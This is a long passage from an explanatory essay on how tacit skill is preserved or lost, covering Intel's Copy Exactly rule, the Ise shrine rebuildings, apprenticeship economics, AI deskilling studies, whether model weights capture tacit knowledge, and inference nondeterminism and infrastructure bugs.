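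Intel then compared each copy with the original at four levels: what went into each machine, what came out of each step, how small test structures performed, and how the finished chips performed. When something did not match, engineers had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else, because the adjustment might upset a property nobody was measuring. Intel could compare only what somebody had thought to measure, whereas a computer can check every digit of a copied checkpoint.

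The first two factories that Intel built as copies in this way matched the original's yield. All three then improved together, because Intel introduced each change everywhere at about the same time. Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle defect appeared in the chips' metal wiring, engineers only had to check the few known differences and look for copying errors. Within a week they traced the defect to a typing mistake in a recipe.

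Most of this evidence comes from Intel. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, found the same pattern when they compared a chip generation from before the rule with one from after it, but Intel's foundation partly funded their work. Intel had also trained its whole staff in statistical quality control in the late 1980s, which probably explains some of the improvement.

### What exact copying costs

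Terwiesch and Xu distinguish the quality of a recipe from a factory's knowledge of how to carry it out. A pianist who moves on to a harder piece plays worse for a while, and a factory that changes its recipe likewise makes some of its practice irrelevant. If *u* is the effort that goes into learning and *v* is the rate at which the recipe changes, the factory's knowledge grows at the rate

*au* − *bv*

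where *a* is the speed of learning and *b* is the disruption that each change causes. In a process with many interacting steps, *b* is large. Terwiesch and Xu show that a company can do best by postponing improvements even if they are free. This is most likely when it understands the process poorly at the start, learning is hard, demand is rising steeply, and the product will sell for only a short time. Those conditions describe a new chip well and a mature product badly.

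Intel had to fill its new plants with the equipment it had used in development, even if suppliers had since brought out something better. A marketing director at one equipment maker said that Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business. According to WikiChip, suppliers also could not modify a part once Intel had approved it, and yearly audits checked that they had not.

Barrett conceded that the rule "drives a lot of our people nuts", because engineers want to tune their own plant. When he announced it to 21 senior managers, one asked whether they would get a vote, and Barrett said yes, but that he had 22 votes. Most of Intel's competitors knew about the method and chose not to use it. Intel did not use it to develop new processes either, because that work depends on trying things out.

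Exact copying preserves important features that no one has noticed yet, such as the short lead on Collins's laser. It would have helped with Fogbank. Under Intel's rule, cleaning an input more thoroughly would have counted as a change, and if safety regulations had required it anyway, it would have been one of the few possible causes to check when the batches failed. But exact copying needs an original that is still running, and the old Fogbank plant was gone by 2000.

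Copying a process also works best when people who know it help to reproduce it. The American battery maker A123 Systems reproduced its South Korean production in the United States with help from a team of Korean engineers, according to the encyclopedia article *Copy Exactly!*. Even so, in 2012 the company had to replace faulty batteries because a welding machine at its Michigan plant was out of adjustment.

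### Building the same shrine again

At the Shinto shrine in Ise, central Japan, carpenters keep their craft alive by rebuilding the main cypress-wood buildings roughly every 20 years. Carpenters have done this since 690, with one long interruption, putting up the new buildings on the plot next door before taking down the old ones. They completed the 62nd rebuilding in 2013, and the next is due in 2033. Someone who starts as an apprentice in his twenties can take a leading part in his forties and advise the others in his sixties.

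Regular rebuilding protects somatic skill, such as the feel of a plane on cypress, which drawings cannot record. It also protects collective knowledge, because a group must repeatedly agree on what counts as good enough. The old shrine stands while the new one is built, so the carpenters can measure it and small errors need not accumulate. If errors did accumulate, a loss of 1 per cent at each of the 61 handovers would have left about 54 per cent of the original skill.

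Rebuilding of the main shrines stopped for more than 120 years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. That is much longer than the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might be enough to lose the skill of designing nuclear weapons. The shrines could be rebuilt because written descriptions survived and carpenters elsewhere had kept building in wood, though historians think their layout changed.

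This kind of practice is expensive. The 2013 rebuilding cost more than 50 billion yen, or about half a billion dollars. Worshippers value the new shrine for its own sake, but a navy that orders an unneeded submarine to keep shipbuilders in practice gets much less for its money. Cheaper projects may be too different from the real work to help, as building surface ships was for Barrow's submarine builders.

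### Letting old and new staff overlap

Most employers use a cheaper method and have newcomers work for a while beside the people they will replace. Newcomers can practise while somebody watches and ask questions that bring out relational knowledge. They may also pick up useful habits that neither they nor their colleagues have noticed. *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019), a laboratory experiment on starting up one production process after another, found that learning from one start-up carried over to the next. It also examined how observing and imitating others affected this carry-over.

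How long newcomers need to overlap with experts varies widely. The second shift at Levitt's car plant watched the first for a week, while new American weapons designers took about five years to become useful. This is probably partly because some jobs depend on knowing what to do when something unusual happens. If a serious fault occurs on average once in ten years, a newcomer who overlaps with an expert for one year has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the expert deal with one, and even five years gives only a 39 per cent chance.

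Overlap fails if the expert retires before the successor arrives, or if the two of them have nothing to make together. It also takes up the most productive people's time. A manager who cancels an overlap saves money immediately, and the damage may not show for years.

In law, banking and medicine, much of this overlap happens without anyone planning it, because senior people need juniors to do their routine work. If AI does that work instead, the overlap may disappear as a side effect.

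### Why novices work cheaply

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide models how this could happen. People in the model spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. An expert's output depends on tacit skill, but the expert also needs a person or a machine to do routine tasks, such as drafting contracts. A novice who does these tasks sees experts at work and later becomes as good as the best expert he worked for, unless he has had a better idea of his own.

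Novices would gladly pay for this training, but they have no money, and they cannot borrow against a skill that no lender can inspect or seize. Instead, they earn it by doing routine work for lower wages than they would otherwise accept. The amount they can give up is limited, because their wage cannot fall below zero and in practice has to cover their living costs.

The expert compares the cost of a novice with that of a machine. Let *w* be the novice's wage for a task and *r* the price of having a machine do it. Novices also need supervision, which gets harder as they take on more. If they already do *L* tasks, one more costs the expert *w* + *cL*, where *c* measures how demanding the supervision is. The expert gives tasks to novices until this equals *r*:

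*L* = (*r* − *w*)/*c*

When machines become cheaper, *L* falls. Experts automate more than is best for society because they keep the savings while later generations bear much of the loss. Once the wage has reached zero, novices would pay to do more tasks and learn more, but they cannot. Novices in the model also cannot tell in advance who the best experts are, so an outstanding expert gets no more for teaching than a mediocre one and has too little reason to choose a novice over a machine.

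The next generation's stock of tacit knowledge, *K*′, depends on this generation's stock, *K*, and on how much contact novices have with experts:

*K*′ = (*L* + *i*)*ᵈ* · *K*

Here *i* stands for new ideas and *d* for how widely experts differ in skill. Ide's preferred value for *d* is 0.5. As in Henrich's model, the best of many teachers is likely to be better than the best of a few.

In one of Ide's examples, *c* is 1, there are no new ideas, and a machine costs 1.2 per task. At a zero wage, *L* is also 1.2, and knowledge grows by about 9.5 per cent per generation. If the machine's price drops to 1.05, growth slows to 2.5 per cent. At 0.75, knowledge shrinks by at least 13 per cent per generation. The decline reinforces itself because novices who can learn less from their seniors demand higher wages, which makes machines more attractive.

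### How much growth might be lost?

Ide also estimated the effect on an economy that keeps growing after the change. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of entry-level tasks, the loss in annual growth, in percentage points, is

100(1 + *g*)[1 − (1 − *ax*^(1/*d*))^(*d*/*T*)]

where *g* is growth before the change, *x* is the share of growth that comes from people learning from one another, and *T* is the length of a career stage in years. Ide set *g* to 2 per cent, *x* to 65 per cent and *T* to 20 years, then varied *x* and *d* to see how much they mattered.

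| Entry-level tasks automated | Lowest estimate | Main estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006 points a year | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

A loss of 0.35 percentage points would lower annual growth from 2 per cent to 1.65 per cent. In that scenario, AI first raises output by 7 per cent. The slower growth cancels this gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. If AI automates 5 per cent of tasks, output in 2100 is less than 3 per cent lower.

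Ide calls these calculations an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out anything AI might contribute to innovation, a very large omission, and assume that companies create no new junior jobs. They also assume that every automated task would have taught a novice something. The shares of automated tasks are guesses too, and nothing in the model rules out a true figure well above 30 per cent.

A version from June 2026 drops these estimates and changes the argument. Novices now compete for places with the best experts. If each leading expert takes four novices, the best quarter of experts can train everyone, and skill doubles in a generation when *d* is 0.5. If machines reduce the number to three, every novice still finds work, but some have to train with weaker mentors, and skill rises by only 73 per cent.

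The revised model also allows for the opposite result. Experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total if machines save them enough time. AI that creates new tasks for juniors has a similar effect. The model alone can't show whether AI weakens the chain, but it gives researchers a reason to find out whom juniors work for as well as how many have jobs.

### What has happened to junior jobs?

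Most of the evidence so far is about job numbers. Ide cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent after generative AI arrived. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. Another study he cites found an 18 per cent fall in weekly postings for entry-level white-collar jobs in the more exposed occupations.

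Other results are more encouraging. Johnston and Makridis found that younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson's group suspects that study's data were not detailed enough. In Brazil, AI seems to have replaced some low-paid office work while helping younger and less experienced people in production.

None of these studies measured skill. People who fail to find a junior job today will be missing from the senior ranks in ten or twenty years, so it is too early to observe the slowdown that Ide models. The fall in junior hiring fits the first step of his argument, but it is not evidence for the later ones.

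Ide draws on Matthew Beane's research into surgery, which offers an older example of this mechanism. Trainee surgeons used to learn by helping with operations, but surgical robots let senior surgeons do more of the work alone, so trainees get less practice. One chief of surgery told Beane that most new surgeons lacked critical skills because "they haven't had any experience doing it". The robots were not AI systems, and this is a senior surgeon's opinion, not a measurement of skill. But the new surgeons had qualified, so a count of posts would not have revealed a lack of skill.

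### Do trained experts get worse?

AI could also weaken the chain if experts who use it lose skill they already have. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

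Researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, colonoscopies were randomly assigned to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. In an analysis that included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after the change.

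If AI caused the entire drop in detection, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would go home with an adenoma that a doctor would previously have found. The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025).

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of it. Patients were randomly assigned to AI or no AI after the change, but they were not randomly assigned to be examined before or after it, so the two groups may have differed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might have influenced the findings. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to 1,382 in the second, and doctors may miss more when they are rushed.

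The results of colonoscopies done with AI are also puzzling, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than before they had the tool. Perhaps their own searching had become so much worse that AI made up for only half the loss. A change in patients or workload would be a simpler explanation.

The fall was also very fast for a loss of skill. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did nearly half of their procedures without AI. By David and Brachet's estimates, a paramedic who took no calls for three months would become only about 1 per cent slower. The two jobs are very different, but the doctors seem more likely to have become less attentive than to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew about the problem. A trial that gave AI to some doctors and withheld it from others over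 the same months would show how much of the fall was due to AI.

Such a trial exists for people who are still learning. In a 2026 experiment published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz shortly afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without one, and were not significantly faster. Because the assistant was assigned at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it shows that people learned less, not that they lost anything they already knew, so it is evidence of a failure of coverage. It also lasted only one session.

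Autopilots raised a similar worry in aviation much earlier. In 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Like rebuilding the shrine at Ise, this is meant to preserve skill through regular practice. Occasional practice may not be enough for colonoscopy, since the Polish doctors were still working without AI about half the time when their detection rate fell. A hospital would also have to keep measuring how well its doctors do without AI, because their results with it could hide a decline until the tool became unavailable.

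## Do a model's weights hold tacit skill at all?

If an institution uses a trained model to keep the skill of its departing experts, copying the model's weights will preserve everything that training captured but can't add what training missed. In the formula *cρⁿ*, exact copying makes *ρ* equal to 1, which leaves *c*, the share of the skill that the model captured. If *c* is close to zero, every copy will lack most of the skill.

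Good performance on a test does not prove that *c* is high. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly. Every horse picture in its training data carried a watermark, and the classifier was responding to the watermark, not the horse. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tests did not reveal the problem. An exact copy of the weights would also have responded to the watermark and been unable to recognise horses.

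### Tacit knowledge inside a network

Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies wanted a category between explicit rules, which a programmer writes into a system and others can read, and mere conformity, where a system's answers happen to fit a rule. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its answers alone may not show which rule it uses, if either.

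Davies set three conditions. "Semantic description" requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something, as words do. "Causal systematicity" requires inputs with a common meaning to have a common cause inside the system. For example, all the ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is should go through one shared component. A network that memorised each question separately could give the same answers but would fail this condition. "Syntactic structure" requires inputs with a common meaning to share some feature that sends them to the right component.

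Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition because the pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so no fixed feature marks every mention of coffee. Budding proposes a weaker condition. A modern language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough, provided that similar inputs then go through the same processing.

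Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. By altering one layer, they could change the model's answer about a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The new answer usually carried over when the question was reworded, and most answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have affected only one of them. However, another group later found that editing other layers worked about as well, so it is unclear where the shared component is. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

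Even if she is right, this is tacit knowledge only in a weak sense. Guidebooks give the location of the Eiffel Tower, and it is tacit in GPT-J only because nobody can read it directly off the weights. The experiment suggests that weights can hold something more general than a list of memorised sentences, which a skill would require, but it does not show that they hold anything an experienced worker could not put into words.

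### What experts tell each other

Collins is more sceptical, mainly because of how scientists share knowledge rather than how networks work. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that much of what a scientific community knows exists only in conversation. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard type of detector could not work. One of them called it "professionally done", but they all chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and the argument resembled those of cranks who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne regard this judgement as collective tacit knowledge, which physicists acquire through years of apprenticeship and small-group conversations that language models don't take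 part in.

Several of these clues leave written traces, including an author's record and a journal's citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar criteria from text alone, but they argue that statistics from past writing would rule out every new idea, whereas physicists will briefly consider even a wild one if it comes from someone they respect. They do not report showing the professor's paper to a model, so their case does not show how different its assessment would have been.

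In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a version of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the usual game, a contestant picks one of three boxes, two of which hold goats and one a car. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. All 20 models recommended switching, but the ten people whose answers the researchers kept all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. In that case it is better to stay, because the first box holds a goat two times in three.

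This was a small test, and the models are now old. Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass it, but only because people will by then have discussed the puzzle in writing. That makes it difficult to refute their explanation with any published puzzle. They also report a result that fits their explanation badly. ChatGPT failed a 2023 version of the game with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. Once it could solve that, Collins tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably nobody had written about this version before. Collins and Thorne say that how ChatGPT solved it remains a puzzle.

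Collins and Thorne conclude more broadly that models fail whenever a question has no precedent in writing. A result in mathematics now contradicts this. Chuma and colleagues mention that in July 2026 somebody using the AI model Fable found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain algebraic operations can be reversed. Anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation. Collins and Thorne allow for machine discoveries in what they call hypernormal science, where experts agree so completely on the rules that progress consists of solving puzzles already set. Mathematics may qualify, but that would make it a large exception to their conclusion.

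A narrower version of their argument holds. A model cannot learn a judgement that a closed group forms in conversation if nothing the group writes reflects it. How much expert judgement is like this probably varies greatly between trades.

### An assistant trained on the best workers

Customer support by chat is a good place to look for tacit skill in a model, because the whole job leaves a written record. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with a company's software. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore.

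The assistant's developer had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on past conversations. Labels showed how long each conversation took and whether the agent had solved the problem, and conversations handled by top performers counted for more. Nobody had to write down what those agents did well. For example, they tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, which saved time later.

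With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a slight fall in quality. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the comparison is not a true experiment, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that gave a similar assistant to agents chosen at random. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher customer ratings.

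It is harder to say whether the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits. Beginners gained most, which fits that explanation, since top agents had little to learn from their own methods. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. But an assistant that only wrote good English and found the right page of the manual would also help beginners most, and this one did supply links to the company's technical documents. To separate the two effects, the developer would have needed a second assistant trained on the chats of average agents. Without that comparison, one can say only that the best agents' habits probably account for part of the gain.

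The system sometimes went down for minutes or hours, which showed what agents could do without it. Those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it. Agents who had used it for only a month showed little of this improvement, and those who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed none. These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and they measure only the length of chats, not whether the agent solved the problem. Even so, some skill had apparently passed from experienced agents into the model's weights, and from there to other people who may never have met them.

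The opposite happened to the Polish doctors, whose unaided detection rate fell after they began using AI. This may be because each suggested reply gave the support agents an example to learn from, while the doctors got only a mark on a screen.

The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. The study covers about 3 million chats, or roughly 580 per agent. If a problem comes up once in 1,000 chats, an agent with 580 chats has a 56 per cent chance of never having met it. The combined records would still contain about 3,000 examples, and a model can learn from all of them, far more than an apprentice could see by sitting beside one expert. For the rarest problems there were too few examples, and the assistant gave no suggestions.

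### Putting the skill into words

A model that has picked up an expert's habits might also be able to describe them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with 700 real chats between maths tutors and young children. Each chat ends with a mistake, such as the answer 99 to 6 × 9 + 2, and comes with the novice tutor's reply and one that an expert teacher wrote later. The researchers gave examples to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to write out the steps experts follow. They compared its guidance with a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

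They then asked people with no experience of tutoring maths to reply to five mistakes each. Some received guidance that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations, some received the experts' own guide, and some received none. The final sample was 456 people. Novices with GPT-4o's guidance came closer to the experts' scores than those with the experts' guide. GPT-4o also wrote better replies with its own guidance than with the experts' guide.

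Polanyi's account would predict this. In an interview, experts can describe only what they are aware of doing, but their replies also show what they do without being aware of it. The model's advantage came mainly from describing how experts communicate with a pupil.

GPT-4o also scored the replies for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and it may favour replies that follow advice from a model. To check the scores, Cho and colleagues asked experienced tutors to rate 40 replies. No pupils took part in the experiment, so it measured the quality of the replies but not whether they helped anyone learn.

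Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, looked for concepts that one model cannot explain to another. Their method resembles a guessing game:

1. A model called the transmitter gets a description of a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and marks each of a set of texts as fitting it or not.
2. A second model, the receiver, sees only the texts and the marks, and writes its own description of the concept.
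3. The transmitter applies both descriptions to new texts, and the researchers measure how well the two sets of marks match.

They score the match as mutual information, the number of bits of information that one set of marks gives about the other. If half the texts fit the concept, perfect agreement scores 1 bit, 90 per cent agreement scores about 0.53, and chance-level agreement scores zero.

The researchers tested about 1,200 concepts from eight fields on models of different sizes, then extrapolated to models of unlimited capacity. Models can already communicate concepts that depend on one part of a text, such as a surprise ending. As they improve, they may also communicate concepts that depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent. For other concepts, such as "comic voice", their performance levels off too low. These concepts tend to depend on an awareness of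 identity and social groups. Showing the receiver examples helped only a little. Yet people agreed moderately or well on 76 per cent of the concepts on which the models reached a limit.

That last group looks much like Collins's collective knowledge. But the limits are extrapolated from weak signals. In one check on 55 criteria, the score was about 0.05 bits, which means agreement on about 63 per cent of texts if the texts are evenly split.

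The study also measures what one model can describe to another, which may be less than what it can do. A model might score low in the guessing game because it judges comic voice well but can't describe it, as a cyclist can't describe how he keeps his balance. Copying the weights would then preserve a skill that no written guide could. Low scores might also mean that the model never learned to judge comic voice, in which case there would be no such skill to copy.

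The two studies are compatible. A good reply to a child's mistake depends largely on things visible in a short exchange, and Spangher and colleagues found that such concepts are the easiest to convey.

### Skills that leave few records

All these studies concern written work. Manual skill often leaves little behind except the product, as with the hand-built F-1 engines.

Weights can encode more than language, however. A network can turn camera images and the positions of a robot's joints into commands for its motors. Engineers train such networks by guiding a robot through a task many times or by having it practise in simulation. By 2025 robots trained in these ways could walk over rough ground and fold laundry, though they were less dependable in unfamiliar places. Much of the difficulty is a lack of data. The internet contains trillions of words but very little about how hard a craftsman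 presses on a tool, so somebody has to record each new skill deliberately.

Driving is easier to record because the vehicle can log it automatically. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites fleets of self-driving vehicles as systems that learn from such data on an industrial scale. A vehicle's records capture the physical control and, because they include how other drivers reacted, some of the collective knowledge that traffic demands.

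Collins and Thorne distinguish actions that people can perform by repeating the same movement, such as a salute, from actions that must change with the social setting, such as a greeting. Recordings of movement may be enough to teach a robot to salute. To greet people properly, it would also need to learn who they are to each other and what they would find rude.

Knowledge of a particular workplace is also difficult to capture because it is scattered among the people who work there. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect all such knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is weakening his argument. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a large retailer can now work this out from its sales data. Unlike sales, which tills record automatically, an experienced worker's sense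 that a machine sounds wrong goes unrecorded.

Capturing local knowledge may also lead people to acquire less of it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager has less reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes once head office can copy what she knows, because it then depends on her less.

An institution can also use an AI agent to collect what its employees know. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that tries to find out what each column in a company's data table means. It questions employees one at a time and follows up when someone mentions a colleague who might know more. It recovered the full description in 94.9 per cent of 864 trials, and it could do so without speaking to the one specialist who had known everything. But the employees were also language models, and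 each piece of knowledge was a fact that they could state in a sentence. Real employees may be busy, unwilling to help or unaware that what they know matters. The trials suggest that an agent can piece together facts that nobody has collected, but they did not test skills that people can't put into words.

### Learning on the job

A new employee learns most of this by working in the same place for months. The machine equivalent is continual learning, in which a system acquires lasting skills during use. None of the systems in these studies, including the one in Cho and colleagues' October 2026 paper, learns this way, so they rely on substitutes.

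One substitute is to show the model the relevant records each time it does a task. Cho and colleagues put tutoring conversations into GPT-4o's instructions, and their results also held when the model searched a store of conversations instead. This requires no training and works as soon as records exist. But it doesn't change the weights, so the model has to read the records again for the next task, and it can't draw on experience that nobody recorded.

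The other substitute is to retrain the model from time to time, as the developer of the customer-support assistant did with newer chats. Agents who joined later, and so may have started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who had joined earlier, so retraining brought no visible harm or improvement. Retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the weights to add one thing damages others. Budding mentions this risk even for edits to single facts.

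Retraining also needs good new examples. The best support agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Because the developer used those chats to train later versions, the assistant could learn partly from its own suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of decline during their study, but they warn that future versions might be worse at solving new problems.

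Collins and Thorne suggest that, because models can now handle speech, a research group might try letting one listen to its conversations and pick up its ways of judging, as Collins did in 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They don't report that anyone has done this. They think such a model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before specialising, as Collins does. They also see a danger in models that learn from speech of every kind, because expert communities control who takes part in their discussions and models would have no such filter.

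### Which kinds does a model capture?

Training a model requires plentiful records of people using a skill, but nobody has to make the skill explicit. How well a model captures Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge therefore does not follow his order of difficulty, which runs from relational to collective.

| Kind | Well captured | Partly captured | Hardly captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Habits visible in large written records, such as support chats | Facts scattered among staff who are willing to answer questions | Details that nobody noticed or recorded |
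| Somatic | | Movements that engineers have recorded or simulated, such as walking and driving | Handwork that has left only its products |
| Collective | The rules of a widely written language | Judgements that show up only indirectly in writing | Judgements that a small group shares only in conversation |

The bottom row is surprising because the rules of a living language are one of Collins's own examples of collective knowledge, and language models have mastered them. Collins and Thorne partly acknowledge this when they say that neural networks "come much closer to embedding themselves in human societies" than earlier kinds of AI did. Language models still lack the knowledge held by small communities that talk more than they write.

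This weakens the case for exact copying in trades that only a few people practise, where the need is greatest. Small trades produce few records, and much of their work is done by hand or worked out in conversation. A model trained on what the Fogbank makers left behind would have learned very little of their skill, and copying the model exactly would not have recovered the rest.

Institutions can capture more of a skill by recording experts while they are still doing the work. If Cho and colleagues' result holds for other trades, Rocketdyne might have preserved more by recording the F-1's builders at work as well as interviewing them.

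## What does a copy of the weights preserve, and how can the skill still be lost?

Copying a model's checkpoint preserves as much of a skill as the model has captured. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link carrying 10 billion bits a second can move it in about 13 minutes. The receiving computer then compares the file's fingerprint, or checksum, with the original's. With a common 256-bit checksum, a damaged file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching by accident.

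Disks fail, so an archive needs several copies of the weights. Suppose it keeps three, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and replaces failed copies every year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which adds up to about 1.2 per cent over a century. But copies that belong to one company are not independent, because a bankruptcy, a court order or a lost encryption key can affect all of them at once.

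The file also needs programs, settings and hardware to run it, and the checksum covers none of these.

### The same weights, different answers

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Running a language model takes billions of additions, and tiny differences can tip the choice between two words that are almost equally likely, after which the model chooses every later word based on different preceding text.

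The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It set Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, to pick the most probable next token (a short piece of text) every time, which should rule out chance. It then sent the model the same prompt 1,000 times, asking it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers came in 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

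Thinking Machines traced this variation to batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the number of requests. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so to them the answers seem to vary at random. Engineers often blame chips that do many sums in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was exactly the same every time.

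When the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the company's best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A business that pays for computing by the second has little reason to accept that delay unless it needs identical answers.

Differences between a model's answers usually don't matter. One answer can say "Queens" and another "New York City" and both be right, and human experts rarely explain something in the same words twice. But small differences can cause problems when a model learns by trial and error, because one program usually produces its answers while another adjusts the weights. In one of Thinking Machines' training runs on maths problems, the two programs' arithmetic differed enough that the model's score collapsed partway through. Training went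 smoothly when the programs matched exactly, and also when the engineers left the mismatch in place but corrected for it.

Companies can also round the weights themselves to save memory. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. If these are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.70 becomes 0.73. Many such errors cancel out, so the rounded model may do nearly as well on ordinary tasks. But it is not an exact copy, and someone who kept only the rounded version cannot recover the original weights.

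### A skill that came and went

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse, and some suspected the company was cutting costs. Anthropic, which had found three overlapping bugs, replied that it never lowers quality because of demand and that "infrastructure bugs alone" were to blame (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The first, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and, according to InfoQ (2025), 16 per cent at the worst hour, on 31 August. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* explains that the routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server tended to be sent there again. As a result, some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

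In late August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained basic errors. The problem affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week. Meanwhile, a change to Anthropic's code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug disrupted the step that selects the most likely tokens and affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

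Anthropic runs its models on three makes of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When a defect appeared in Intel's copied factories, engineers could find the cause more easily because they had deliberately kept the differences between plants few. As with Fogbank, Anthropic's problem was in something people hadn't thought of as part of the skill.

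The repair was much easier than retraining a workforce. The faults had not changed the weights, so the models were as good as before once engineers corrected the software. They began the fixes in early September and finished by the 18th.

Anyone who stores a model for decades will have to run it on new chips with new software, and could introduce faults like these with no users to report them. A sensible precaution would be to store a few thousand questions with the probabilities the model originally gave for its answers. Because of rounding, the probabilities on the new system will rarely match the originals exactly, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Thinking Machines warns against loosening the limit whenever a test fails, since the discrepancy may come from a real bug.

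### Withdrawing a model

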